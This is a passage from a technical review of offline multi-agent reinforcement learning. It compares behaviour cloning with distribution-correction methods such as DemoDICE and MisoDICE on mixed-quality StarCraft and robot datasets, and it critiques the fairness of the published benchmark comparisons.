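Matsunaga and colleagues used a harder version of Bridge, in which both agents start on the bridge. Their first moves are optimal only if both go left or both go right, and the direction determines which agent backs off. The table gives average returns, with standard errors over five training runs, for training on the 500 flawless episodes alone and with 500 random episodes added. MADTKD trains one sequence model on the whole team's behaviour and then teaches each agent its own part.

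| | Optimal data | Optimal plus random data |
|---|---|---|
| Average return in the data | −1.26 | −4.56 |
| Behaviour cloning | −2.21 ± 0.90 | −5.88 ± 0.49 |
| OptiDICE, extended naively | −2.71 ± 0.69 | −1.76 ± 0.17 |
| AlberDICE | −1.27 ± 0.03 | −1.29 ± 0.00 |
| ICQ | −1.81 ± 0.12 | −6.01 ± 0.00 |
| OMAR | −6.01 ± 0.00 | −6.01 ± 0.00 |
| MADTKD | −4.31 ± 0.27 | −6.58 ± 0.26 |

On the optimal data, cloning scored 0.50 more than OptiDICE, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.1, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. On the mixed data, OptiDICE led by 4.12, about eight standard errors. The random episodes therefore greatly harmed cloning, which ignores rewards, but had no detectable effect on the two methods that use correction weights. Using rewards wasn't enough to prevent the harm, since ICQ's score fell as far as cloning's. OMAR had already failed on the optimal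 data, where its agents learned to move towards each other and collide.

Cloning's loss comes from dilution rather than a shortage of good examples, because both datasets contain all 500 flawless episodes. The two averages in the table imply that the random episodes earned about −7.9 each. The clones did worse than the data they copied. The random episodes probably lasted longer than the flawless ones, in which case they supplied more than half of the recorded steps. A clone also chooses between expert and random behaviour at every step, whereas each recorded episode was entirely one or the other.

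OptiDICE does better on the mixed data than the XOR calculation would suggest, since its agents should still pick mismatched first moves about half the time. Coverage may explain this. One of the two mismatches sends both agents backwards, into a position that no flawless episode contains. Random play does visit such positions, so the learner could learn from the mixed data how to recover. But OptiDICE's improvement of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.7 and could be due to chance. The two datasets also differ in average quality, coverage and size. A third dataset with 1,000 flawless episodes would have shown how much size matters by itself.

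### Expert data with weaker data added

Adding poor data can also hurt cloning with a single agent. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets*, added random data to expert data for three simulated robots, keeping every expert sample. They used the scoring scale of D4RL, a standard collection of single-agent datasets, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Cloning's score fell from 111.5 to 69.6 on the one-legged Hopper, from 105.2 to 47.3 on the running robot HalfCheetah, and from 56.0 to 11.3 on the two-legged Walker2d.

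Cai and colleagues' own method combines a critic with a cloning penalty. The penalty is stronger in states where the recorded actions vary little, and it pushes the policy towards one cluster of recorded actions instead of their average. With random data added, the method kept its full score on Hopper and HalfCheetah but fell from 106.9 to 20.7 on Walker2d. They acknowledge that training on the expert part alone would have been better there, and suggest that the penalty should also depend on how well the recorded behaviour performed. The cloning results are less certain because the scores on pure data come from earlier papers, while those on mixed data come from Cai and colleagues' own code.

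Bui and colleagues compared ComaDICE with four conservative methods on multi-agent MuJoCo datasets of several quality levels. The ± values show the spread across runs.

| Robot and method | Expert | Medium | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ComaDICE | 2,827.7 ± 62.9 | 822.6 ± 66.2 | 1,362.4 ± 522.9 |
| Hopper, OMIGA | 859.6 ± 709.5 | 1,189.3 ± 544.3 | 709.0 ± 595.7 |
| Ant, ComaDICE | 2,056.9 ± 5.9 | 1,425.0 ± 2.9 | 1,813.9 ± 68.4 |
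| Ant, OMIGA | 2,055.5 ± 1.6 | 1,418.4 ± 5.4 | 1,720.3 ± 110.6 |
| HalfCheetah, ComaDICE | 4,082.9 ± 45.7 | 2,664.7 ± 54.2 | 3,889.7 ± 81.6 |
| HalfCheetah, OMIGA | 3,383.6 ± 552.7 | 3,608.1 ± 237.4 | 2,948.5 ± 518.9 |
| HalfCheetah, BCQ | 2,992.7 ± 629.7 | 2,590.5 ± 1,110.4 | 3,543.7 ± 780.9 |

Across five methods and three robots, 13 of the 15 scores were lower on medium-expert data than on expert data. Only BCQ and CQL on HalfCheetah scored higher, and CQL gained less than five points. Many of the changes were small relative to the spread, including BCQ's rise on HalfCheetah and OMIGA's fall on Hopper. ComaDICE's declines were clearer, especially on Hopper, where its score fell by more than half.

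This comparison doesn't include behaviour cloning, so it can't show whether ComaDICE lost less than imitation would have. A rough substitute is the midpoint between a method's expert and medium scores, which is about what a learner would score if it followed the expert behaviour half the time and the medium behaviour the other half. On HalfCheetah, ComaDICE scored 3,890 against a midpoint of 3,374, so it seems to have filtered out much of the medium behaviour. On Ant, it scored only slightly above the midpoint (1,814 against 1,741), and OMIGA scored slightly below its own midpoint. On Hopper, ComaDICE scored below the midpoint (1,362 against 1,825), although its runs varied a lot.

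Medium data could still have helped by including recoveries from mistakes, as Kumar and colleagues argue for noisy data. There was little room for improvement on Ant, where ICQ, OMIGA and ComaDICE all scored between 2,050 and 2,057 with the expert data, which looks like a ceiling. On Hopper, OMIGA scored less than a third of what ComaDICE did with the same expert data, yet adding medium data still didn't help it. For these robots, any benefit from broader coverage was usually smaller than the harm from diluting the expert data.

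Some mixed datasets have no unmixed version for comparison. Matsunaga and colleagues' football data contain 1,000 expert episodes and 1,000 from teams that performed about 60% as well. Every method trained on both sets together, so the results rank the methods on mixed data but can't show how much mixing lowered any method's performance.

### Four grades of data for a divided robot

*Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, from October 2026, does include behaviour cloning. It takes D4RL's single-agent recordings and divides each robot's joints between two or three agents, each of which sees only part of the robot. Its new method infers a hidden overall state from the agents' histories, then trains several models to predict the results of the agents' combined actions. It improves the policies using both recorded and predicted steps. MOMA-PPO, an earlier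 method, also learns from predicted steps.

| Robot | Data | Cloning | OMAR | MOMA-PPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Random | 3.2 | 9.5 | 17.0 | 31.2 |
| Hopper | Medium | 21.8 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 28.6 |
| Hopper | Full replay | 14.7 | 1.9 | 31.3 | 34.7 |
| Hopper | Expert | 37.4 | 1.8 | 18.9 | 29.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 2.3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 24.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 44.6 | 41.8 | 50.4 | 46.1 |
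| HalfCheetah | Full replay | 25.9 | 33.5 | 50.1 | 43.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Expert | 5.6 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 19.8 |
| Walker2d | Random | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 20.3 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 29.6 |
| Walker2d | Full replay | 22.5 | 1.0 | 26.5 | 63.6 |
| Walker2d | Expert | 106.0 | 1.8 | 75.2 | 85.4 |

Cloning scored highest on the expert data for Hopper and Walker2d. Its lead on Hopper was only about one and a half times the spread across runs, but its lead on Walker2d was more convincing. Cloning lost most of its score on Walker2d's replay data, where the new method scored nearly three times as high. Replay data are worse on average than expert data and more varied. The variety helps a method that has to predict the effects of many actions, while a cloned policy copies the early mistakes along with the later successes.

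On HalfCheetah, all four methods did worse with expert data than with medium data. Cloning scored 5.6 with expert data and 44.6 with medium data. Expert recordings cover few states, so copying errors may compound quickly, and dividing control of the robot among agents probably makes this worse. A single agent that cloned HalfCheetah's expert data scored 105.2 in Cai and colleagues' comparison, although its training and perhaps its data differed. High-quality data therefore doesn't guarantee good results when the agents see less than the expert did. None of the four methods uses distribution correction, so the results compare imitation only with conservative and model-based learning.

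The paper also separates the effect of size from that of coverage, under the assumption that the prediction error falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ recorded steps. The expected loss relative to an optimal policy is then at most

$$2R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\,K}{(1-\gamma)\,N}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the range of possible discounted returns, $K$ describes how fast the models learn, and $C$ measures coverage as $C^*$ does in Kumar and colleagues' bounds, but for the policy the method learns as well as the optimal one. If $C$ stays the same, four times as much data halves the bound.

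Suppose instead that someone doubles the dataset by adding poor behaviour that contains none of the joint actions either policy takes. $N$ doubles, but so does $C$, because the useful samples are now half as large a share of the data, so the bound doesn't change. In theory, then, diluting the data doesn't hurt a model-based method, since the models can still learn what a bad action leads to, whereas a clone may learn to repeat it.

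On Walker2d, the loss dropped steeply as the dataset grew and levelled off at about 500,000 samples. For all four grades of data, models trained on 500,000 samples in stages led to better policies than models trained on the same samples all at once.

### When teammates differ in skill

In the experiments so far, each episode came from a team whose members were about equally good. In practice, one member may be much worse than the rest, as when two people with different levels of skill each operate one of two robotic arms. The shared reward doesn't show which member was responsible for the result. Discarding the bad episodes doesn't solve this, because every episode may contain both good and bad individual behaviour.

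In *Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tian, Kuang and colleagues built mixed-quality datasets by choosing each agent's policy separately from pools of random, medium and expert policies. On one StarCraft map with two Stalkers and three Zealots, every episode of the "medium-quality" data has one random Stalker and one random Zealot alongside three experts. If each agent is cloned separately, the random Stalker's clone also plays at random.

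Their method, SIT, first divides the team's reward among the agents. It fits the recorded reward $r$ by

$$r \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\, f(o_i,a_i),$$

where $f$ is a reward network that all agents share and the weights $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1, depend on the state and on what each agent saw and did. Several copies of the model make separate estimates, and SIT relies less on credits about which they disagree. It then splits each episode into individual records and scores each record by the credit that the agent went on to earn. During training it draws high-scoring records more often. Agents of the same type share their records, so the random Stalker's successor can learn from the expert Stalker.

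| Two Stalkers and three Zealots | Low-quality data | Medium-quality data |
|---|---|---|
| Average return in the data | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| BCQ, team version | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| CQL, team version | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| ICQ | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| SIT | 12.3 | 14.8 |

SIT scored highest on all 12 StarCraft datasets, two for each of six maps. Cloning came within 0.6 points of the data's average return every time, so here it performed about as well as the team that produced the data. BCQ, a conservative method, beat cloning on five of the six low-quality datasets but lost to it on five of the six medium-quality ones, so whether it outperforms cloning can depend on data quality.

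Two further tests suggest that SIT benefits from the unequal skill of agents in the data, not just from a better critic. When all agents were equally skilled, whether random, medium or expert, SIT only matched ICQ. And when Tian and colleagues randomly swapped observations and actions between agents before training ICQ, ICQ didn't improve, because swapping leaves the proportion of good individual records unchanged. Drawing good records more often made a large difference in a harder test, where 99.5% of the data came from entirely random teams and only the remaining 0.5% included any medium-level agents.

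Sharing records works only if the agents are interchangeable and the credits are roughly right. The credits can't be right in the XOR game, where AA and BB earn 0 but AB earns 1. Two agents with identical observations get the same credit for the same action, so the credits for A and B must both be 0 to match the rewards for AA and BB. The model then predicts 0 for AB as well. StarCraft is a favourable case for dividing up the reward because its units can often contribute on their own.

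### Beyond the average return

A dataset label such as "medium" describes little beyond the average return. *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Formanek, Beyers and colleagues, 2026) surveys 13 papers in the field. Most generated their own datasets, and only three reported the standard deviation of the returns. The paper then presents experiments that vary one property of the data at a time.

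Three of these experiments used StarCraft maps and two conservative methods, ICQ and a version of CQL in which each agent learns its own critic. In the first, the trained teams improved steadily as the average return in the data rose from 7 to 16 and the standard deviation stayed at about 2. In the second, the average return and the number of episodes stayed the same, at 10 for the return, while the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 6. The teams did best at intermediate standard deviations. A moderate spread probably gives the learner some better episodes to favour, whereas a very wide one also adds many bad episodes.

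For the third, Formanek and colleagues took two "medium" datasets from different sources for a single map and trained only the version of CQL. They selected 4,992 episodes from each so that the two sets had the same average return (12.05), the same standard deviation (4.36) and almost identical histograms. The trained teams still performed very differently. To find out why, they measured joint state-action coverage, which is the number of distinct state and joint-action pairs in a dataset divided by its total number of pairs. Coverage was 0.10 for one dataset and 0.83 for the other, so about 90% of the pairs in the first were repeats.

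This experiment rules out return and size as explanations, but it doesn't prove that coverage was the cause. The two sources trained their teams differently, so the datasets could also differ in their conventions or in how their mistakes cluster. The coverage measure only counts how many different things the data contain, so random play can score very highly even when the data lack what a good team needs. The score also depends on how the game describes its state. In one collection, nearly every dataset scored close to 1 because its observations contained many extra features, which makes exact repeats rare.

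A fourth experiment, on a running robot with two agents, used two datasets whose returns had matching averages and standard deviations but, this time, differently shaped histograms. Training on the two datasets again gave clearly different results. None of these four experiments tested cloning or distribution correction, so the most carefully controlled evidence about data does not directly show which of the two copes better.

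Indirect evidence comes from published results on 43 StarCraft datasets in three collections. Formanek and colleagues calculated rank correlations between dataset properties and the scores of methods trained on the datasets. A correlation of 1 means that the datasets are in the same order whether ranked by the property or by the score. Only one collection, with 12 datasets, had results for distribution correction.

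| Property of the data | Cloning | OptiDICE | AlberDICE | ComaDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Number of recorded steps | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation of returns | 0.18 | 0.08 | −0.27 | 0.15 |
| Skewness of returns | −0.46 | −0.58 | −0.34 | −0.43 |
| Joint coverage | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Scores under distribution correction follow the average return of the dataset about as closely as scores under cloning do, which gives no sign that correction makes a team less dependent on the quality of its data. With only 12 datasets, a correlation of 0.3 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so the differences between methods mean little. The datasets also come from different maps, and both the recorded and the trained teams tend to score well on easy maps. This raises the correlation for every method, however well it handles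 poor data.

Combining the collections also makes it hard to separate the effect of coverage from that of dataset size. Across all 43 datasets, coverage correlated negatively with the scores of CQL and ICQ (−0.21 and −0.32). This may not mean that variety is harmful, because the collection with the highest coverage, where the extra features inflate the measure, also had the smallest datasets, and both methods did poorly on it. Within the collection that Formanek and colleagues built, where every dataset has about a million steps, the same correlations were positive (0.41 and 0.19). In a third collection, larger datasets went with slightly lower scores for most methods, including cloning. Size therefore has no consistent effect across the collections, which also differ in how their makers produced the data.

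Skewness, the measure most relevant to mixed data, is positive when a dataset has a few high-return episodes among many poor ones. All nine methods tested on the 12 datasets did worse as skewness rose, and OptiDICE had the strongest negative correlation, even though reweighting should be most useful on skewed data. Lower average returns in the skewed datasets may explain part of this, but the results show no sign that correction weights reliably pick out rare successes.

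## Experiments on demonstrations without rewards

Without recorded rewards, the learner has to work out which demonstrations are good, and the data alone may not be enough to do so. *Imitating the Imperfect* trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each sample. The classifier can separate optimal from suboptimal behaviour because demonstrators mix the two in different proportions. But it can't identify which is optimal, since swapping the two labels would leave the data unchanged. The method therefore needs an expert to label at least one sample.

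Bui, Mai and Nguyen's method for teams, MisoDICE, uses a language model to assess how well each team played, whereas other methods start from a small set of demonstrations known to be expert or assume that most of the data are good.

### The DemoDICE objective

MisoDICE extends a single-agent method. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, consider an agent with a small expert dataset and a larger imperfect one. Expert demonstrations cover only a small fraction of the possible states and actions, and they argue that this makes offline methods that rely on expert data alone very unstable. DemoDICE therefore looks for a policy that matches the expert data but also stays near the union of the two datasets:

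$$\min_{\pi}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{E})+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{U}),$$

where $d^E$ and $d^U$ are the distributions of states and actions in the expert data and in the union. The two terms combine into

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\log\frac{d^{E}(s,a)}{d^{U}(s,a)}\right]-(1+\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{U}).$$

This is the OptiDICE problem with the log-ratio as the reward and a penalty of strength $1+\alpha$, so the correction weight is $\exp(e_\nu/(1+\alpha)-1)$. At $\alpha=0$ in a one-step task, the weights are proportional to $d^E/d^U$, so the weighted data have the same distribution as the expert data. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* argues that staying near the whole dataset can be too conservative when the imperfect data are highly suboptimal.

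The learner can't observe the ratio, so DemoDICE trains a discriminator to tell expert samples from samples of the union. Its output $c$ gives the ratio as $c/(1-c)$, as in the weighted cloning that Li, Xu and colleagues analysed. Suppose 200 of 1,200 equally long episodes are expert. Behaviour that appears only in the expert episodes is six times as common in the expert data as in the union, so its reward is $\log 6$, about 1.8. No reward can be higher, because the union includes the expert data. Behaviour that is equally common in expert and poor episodes gets 0, and behaviour found only in poor episodes gets a large negative reward.

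DemoDICE then fits the value function $\nu$ and extracts a policy by weighted cloning, as *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) skips the reward and value function and uses a discriminator to weight the cloning directly. A value function should help most in states the expert never visited. Every recorded action there has a low ratio, but the value function can still favour the actions that lead back to expert states.

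### From unlabelled episodes to a team policy

For each StarCraft map, Bui and colleagues mixed 200 episodes from an expert team with 1,000 from a poor team and removed the labels. MisoDICE then works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, compares 2,000 random pairs of episodes and picks the better-played one in each. Its prompt describes the units' health, deaths, positions, weapon cooldowns and actions.
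2. O-MAPL, a method for learning from preferences in teams, fits an action value $Q$ and a state value $V$ that agree with these choices as far as possible.
3. The reward of each recorded step is estimated as $Q-\gamma V$, where $V$ is the value of the next state. Adding up these rewards gives each episode a score.
4. The $k$ episodes with the highest scores become the "expert" dataset. The main experiments use $k=200$.
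5. A discriminator estimates the ratio between the selected episodes and the whole dataset. It combines one local discriminator per agent.
6. A team value function, also combined from local ones, turns the ratios into a joint correction weight for each step.
7. Each agent clones its own recorded actions using the joint weight.

Refining the language model's choices matters because few of them directly compare an expert episode with a poor one. Only about 28% of random pairs, or roughly 560 of the 2,000, contain one of each. In most of the others, both episodes are poor.

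The combinations in steps 5 and 6 are both linear, like the one in ComaDICE, so the discriminator can't detect good coordination that doesn't show in any single agent's behaviour. In the XOR game, suppose the expert data contain AB and BA equally often, and the union contains all four joint actions equally often. Each agent then chooses A half the time in both datasets. The best linear combination outputs 1/2 for every joint action, so every ratio is 1 and MisoDICE clones the whole dataset.

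### Cloning against correction

Bui and colleagues compared MisoDICE with three versions of behaviour cloning, which maximise

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D^E}\big[\log\pi(\mathbf a\mid\mathbf o)\big]+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{D^U}\big[\log\pi(\mathbf a\mid\mathbf o)\big].$$

Here $D^E$ contains the selected episodes and $D^U$ the whole dataset. Setting $\beta=0$ clones everything, $\beta=1$ clones only the selected episodes, and $\beta=0.5$ gives the two datasets equal weight. Setting $\beta=0.5$ is a crude form of correction, because the selected episodes are in both datasets and so each has seven times the weight of an unselected episode of the same length.

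They also ran DemoDICE separately for each agent, so each had its own discriminator, value function and weights. The table gives average returns on five of the 19 maps, with the spread over four training runs. In 2c_vs_64zg, two agents face 64 enemies. The other names give the StarCraft race and the number of units on each side.

| Map | Cloning, everything | Cloning, half and half | Cloning, selected only | Separate DemoDICE | MisoDICE |
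|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 8.5 ± 0.1 | 9.7 ± 0.3 | 12.6 ± 0.3 | 14.6 ± 1.0 | 16.4 ± 1.3 |
| Protoss 5_vs_5 | 9.2 ± 0.1 | 11.7 ± 0.5 | 10.2 ± 0.5 | 10.9 ± 0.1 | 12.4 ± 0.5 |
| Protoss 20_vs_20 | 10.1 ± 0.2 | 10.4 ± 0.5 | 10.5 ± 0.3 | 11.4 ± 0.5 | 13.5 ± 0.5 |
| Terran 10_vs_11 | 4.7 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.3 | 5.2 ± 0.3 | 5.7 ± 0.5 | 6.4 ± 0.5 |
| Zerg 20_vs_20 | 7.4 ± 0.6 | 9.0 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 8.3 ± 0.4 | 10.2 ± 0.6 |

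Across the 19 maps, half-and-half cloning scored higher than separate DemoDICE on eight, lower on eight and the same on three. By win rate, cloning was ahead on 12 and behind on seven. Separate DemoDICE, the simplest extension of the single-agent method to a team, therefore had no overall advantage over cloning with a fixed sevenfold weight, although it did much better on 2c_vs_64zg.

MisoDICE scored higher than separate DemoDICE and all three versions of cloning on every map. Most of its advantage over separate DemoDICE seems to come from using joint weights, since a version that adds up the agents' values without learned mixing weights also beat separate DemoDICE on 17 maps. But the trained teams were still weak. MisoDICE's best win rate was 20.7%, on Protoss 5_vs_5, and it won less than 2% of battles on four maps.

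O-MAPL can also train a policy directly from the preferences. That policy scored lower than half-and-half cloning on 17 maps, so the preferences were more useful for choosing episodes to copy than for learning a policy directly.

On all three simulated robots, selected-only cloning outscored separate DemoDICE: 158 against 135 on Hopper, 1,911 against 1,826 on Ant, and −73 against −278 on HalfCheetah. MisoDICE scored 207, 2,026 and −72, so it only matched cloning on HalfCheetah. All these methods did very badly on HalfCheetah, where ComaDICE scored over 4,000 from expert data with rewards. The robot experiments still relied on rewards, because language models couldn't interpret the robots' movements well enough to compare them. Bui and colleagues instead used the true returns to choose the better episode in each pair.

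### How many episodes to select, and who labels them

The number of selected episodes mattered a great deal. Of the five values tested, $k=200$ gave MisoDICE its highest return on all 19 maps.

| Map | $k=50$ | $k=200$ | $k=400$ | $k=800$ | $k=1{,}200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 11.8 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Protoss 5_vs_5 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Zerg 20_vs_20 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

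The best value of $k$ equals the number of expert episodes in the dataset, which someone with unlabelled data wouldn't know. With $k=400$, at least half the selected episodes must be poor. At that setting, MisoDICE scored only 9.7 on 2c_vs_64zg, less than cloning only the top 200 episodes.

Bui and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 10, and 0.05 was best or tied for best on every map. Large values did the most harm on 2c_vs_64zg, where the return fell to 10.9 at $\alpha=10$, and on corridor, where it fell from 5.8 to 1.7. These results are consistent with the argument that staying near mostly poor data is too conservative. On 16 maps, 0.05 beat both 0 and 0.1. Chance probably contributed to this, because the penalty strengths at 0, 0.05 and 0.1 are 1, 1.05 and 1.1, and such small differences should hardly affect the weights.

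Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered MisoDICE's return on all 19 maps, though by less than one point on 13 of them. The largest drop was on 2c_vs_64zg, from 16.4 to 12.2.

Asking GPT-4o to choose the better episode in each pair worked slightly better than choosing by true return, and led to a higher win rate on 16 StarCraft maps. Bui and colleagues suggest that returns can mislead because units earn rewards for attacking even when this makes their team lose the battle.

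### What labelling errors do to each method

Labelling errors affect both cloning and correction, because both depend on the selected episodes. If 160 of the 200 selected episodes are expert and 40 are poor, cloning only the selected episodes copies data that are 80% expert.

Now suppose the discriminator can distinguish the two kinds of behaviour but can't memorise which episodes were selected. Expert behaviour gets a ratio of $0.8/(1/6)=4.8$, and poor behaviour gets $0.2/(5/6)=0.24$. In a one-step task with $\alpha=0$, weighting the whole dataset by these ratios again gives data that are 80% expert. Correction uses the 40 expert episodes that the selection missed, but it doesn't undo the labelling errors.

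If this explains the benefit, correction should have less of an advantage when the labels are right. Bui and colleagues repeated the StarCraft experiments with the true labels, and correction compared less favourably than before.

| Number of maps, out of 19 | GPT-4o's labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Selected-only cloning beats half-and-half cloning | 3 | 11 |
| Selected-only cloning beats separate DemoDICE | 0 | 10 |
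| Half-and-half cloning beats separate DemoDICE | 8 (3 ties) | 8 (3 ties) |
| MisoDICE beats all three versions of cloning | 19 | 19 |

Separate DemoDICE beat selected-only cloning everywhere with GPT-4o's labels, but was no better overall with true labels. MisoDICE stayed ahead with true labels, but its median lead over the best version of cloning fell from 1.2 points to 0.5, and many of the remaining leads were smaller than the spread between runs.

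Something besides the labels must also have differed between the two experiments. Cloning everything doesn't use labels, so its scores should have stayed about the same, but they rose on all 19 maps, by an average of 2.0 points. On Protoss 5_vs_5, it scored 9.2 in the experiment with GPT-4o's labels, 9.8 with labels based on returns and 13.3 with true labels. Comparing methods within one experiment is therefore safer than comparing one method across experiments.

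### Whether cloning had a fair chance

Bui and colleagues tried five values of $k$ and six of $\alpha$ for MisoDICE, and the scores in their main comparison are those of the best settings. They describe no similar search for the other methods. If they chose the settings by these scores, the comparison favours MisoDICE.

Cloning was tested at only three values of $\beta$, with a large gap between the last two. With 200 selected episodes out of 1,200, each selected episode has

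$$1+\frac{6\beta}{1-\beta}$$

times the weight of an unselected one. That is 7 at $\beta=0.5$, 35 at $\beta=0.85$ and infinite at $\beta=1$. Teams need sharper weights than single agents, and a ratio of about 34 is what five agents would need, with perfect labels and independent sampling, to play an expert joint action half the time in a state where the expert and poor teams act differently. A version of cloning with $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1 might therefore have been a stronger competitor.

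At $k=1{,}200$, every episode is selected, so the "expert" dataset is identical to the union. Every ratio should then be 1, and MisoDICE should perform much like cloning everything. Yet it scored higher than that version of cloning on all 19 maps, with a median difference of 0.8 points. The labels can't explain this gap, which may come from differences in training settings or implementation. The gap is large compared with MisoDICE's median lead of 1.2 points over the best version of cloning, so it is unclear how much of that lead comes from correction.

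### Other ways to use imperfect demonstrations

Most other recent work on team imitation assumes that the demonstrators are experts. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) introduce MAFIS, which works both offline and with further interaction, in *Multi-Agent Imitation by Learning and Sampling from Factorized Soft Q-Function*. It learns a team action value that combines the agents' own values, and this determines the policy. They report that it outperforms earlier methods on SMACv2, multi-agent MuJoCo and two other sets of tasks. MAFIS is designed to avoid cloning's compounding errors, not to filter out poor demonstrators. The earlier *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) also factorises the team's value and learns from demonstrations by carefully trained expert teams.

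*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) allows for imperfect teamwork. Its method, DTIL, treats a long task as a series of subtasks and learns to represent the different ways teams divide them among their members, some of which are inefficient. This could help with rival conventions, because an agent that commits to a subtask doesn't have to choose between conventions again at every step. But learning to represent an inefficient division of labour doesn't by itself teach agents to avoid it.

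MisoDICE can only give poor behaviour a low weight. For a single agent, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, add a term that pushes the policy away from demonstrations labelled as bad:

$$\min_{\pi}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{G})-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{B}),$$

where $d^G$ and $d^B$ are the distributions of the good and bad data. They prove that the problem stays convex for $\alpha$ up to 1. The penalty for leaving the whole dataset now has strength $1-\alpha$ instead of $1+\alpha$, which makes the weights much sharper. Suppose one action is twice as common in the good data as in the whole dataset and half as common in the bad data, and another action is the reverse. In a one-step task, the good data alone would give the first action 4 times the weight of the second. With $\alpha=0.5$, the new objective gives it 64 times the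 weight. Teams could benefit from such sharp weights, but the same calculation magnifies the effect of a wrong label.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, clone only the expert data and use the poor demonstrations only to help train a language model that evaluates the policy's actions. They argue that a single weight carries too little information about what went wrong, so they describe each recorded step in words that cover progress, the quality of the action and how to correct it. The language model learns from both expert and poor data to produce these descriptions. The policy then learns by cloning, with an added penalty when its action makes the description of the expert's action less likely. They report that, on eight single-agent control tasks, this method outperformed both DemoDICE and discriminator-weighted cloning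 and remained effective when the expert dataset contained some errors.

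## Benchmark comparisons and their re-examination

Researchers usually support a new method by training it and several others, often including behaviour cloning, on standard benchmark datasets and comparing their average scores. Cloning's rank depends on data quality, but also on which version of each competing method the researchers ran, how they tuned it and when they stopped training.

### Cloning in recent StarCraft comparisons

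*Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (Khan, Nahim and colleagues, 2026) tests behaviour cloning, four conservative methods and a new method, QDFM, on two StarCraft maps. Two Stalkers and three Zealots fight an identical team on 2s3z, and five Marines fight six on 5m_vs_6m. The table gives average returns over five training runs. MACQL is conservative Q-learning extended to a team.

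| Map and data | Cloning | MACQL | OMAR | OMIGA | QDFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, medium-replay | 16.71 | 15.30 | 15.10 | 16.27 | 17.06 |
| 5m_vs_6m, expert | 12.13 | 12.17 | 11.32 | 14.95 | 14.99 |
| 5m_vs_6m, medium | 11.21 | 11.26 | 11.01 | 11.48 | 11.58 |
| 5m_vs_6m, medium-replay | 6.89 | 6.66 | 6.83 | 6.74 | 6.94 |
| 5m_vs_6m, poor | 1.30 | 1.54 | 3.43 | 1.24 | 1.67 |

On 2s3z, behaviour cloning beat MACQL and OMAR by about 1.5 points and was level with CFCQL, which scored 16.79. QDFM led cloning by 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.18, which is not significant with five runs. The largest leads over cloning were on expert data, where cloning should do best. Khan and colleagues don't claim that QDFM earns higher returns than existing team methods.

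QDFM starts with a provisional action for every agent and changes one agent's action at a time through random jumps. Training steers these jumps towards actions that a critic rates highly. As the paper defines them, each agent's jumps depend on all the agents' provisional actions. Policies cloned separately for each agent don't have that information, so QDFM could outperform them for that reason rather than because it uses rewards.

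The type of model used for cloning also matters. In *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) cloned the same data with a standard policy, a diffusion model and flow matching, which learns a path from random noise to a realistic action. Diffusion and flow matching can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same situation. In *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added their own method, VGM²P, to largely the same comparison. The table shows the published returns averaged over the four SMAC maps used in both papers, and over three SMACv2 replay datasets.

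| Method | Good | Medium | Poor | SMACv2 replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, standard policy | 16.7 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Cloning, diffusion | 18.4 | 14.5 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Cloning, flow matching | 18.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| BCQ, team version | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 12.3 |
| MACQL | 17.9 | 15.0 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| DoF (diffusion with rewards) | 18.9 | 17.9 | 10.9 | 14.0 |
| MAC-Flow (Lee and colleagues) | 19.4 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
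| VGM²P (Pang and colleagues) | 19.2 | 17.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

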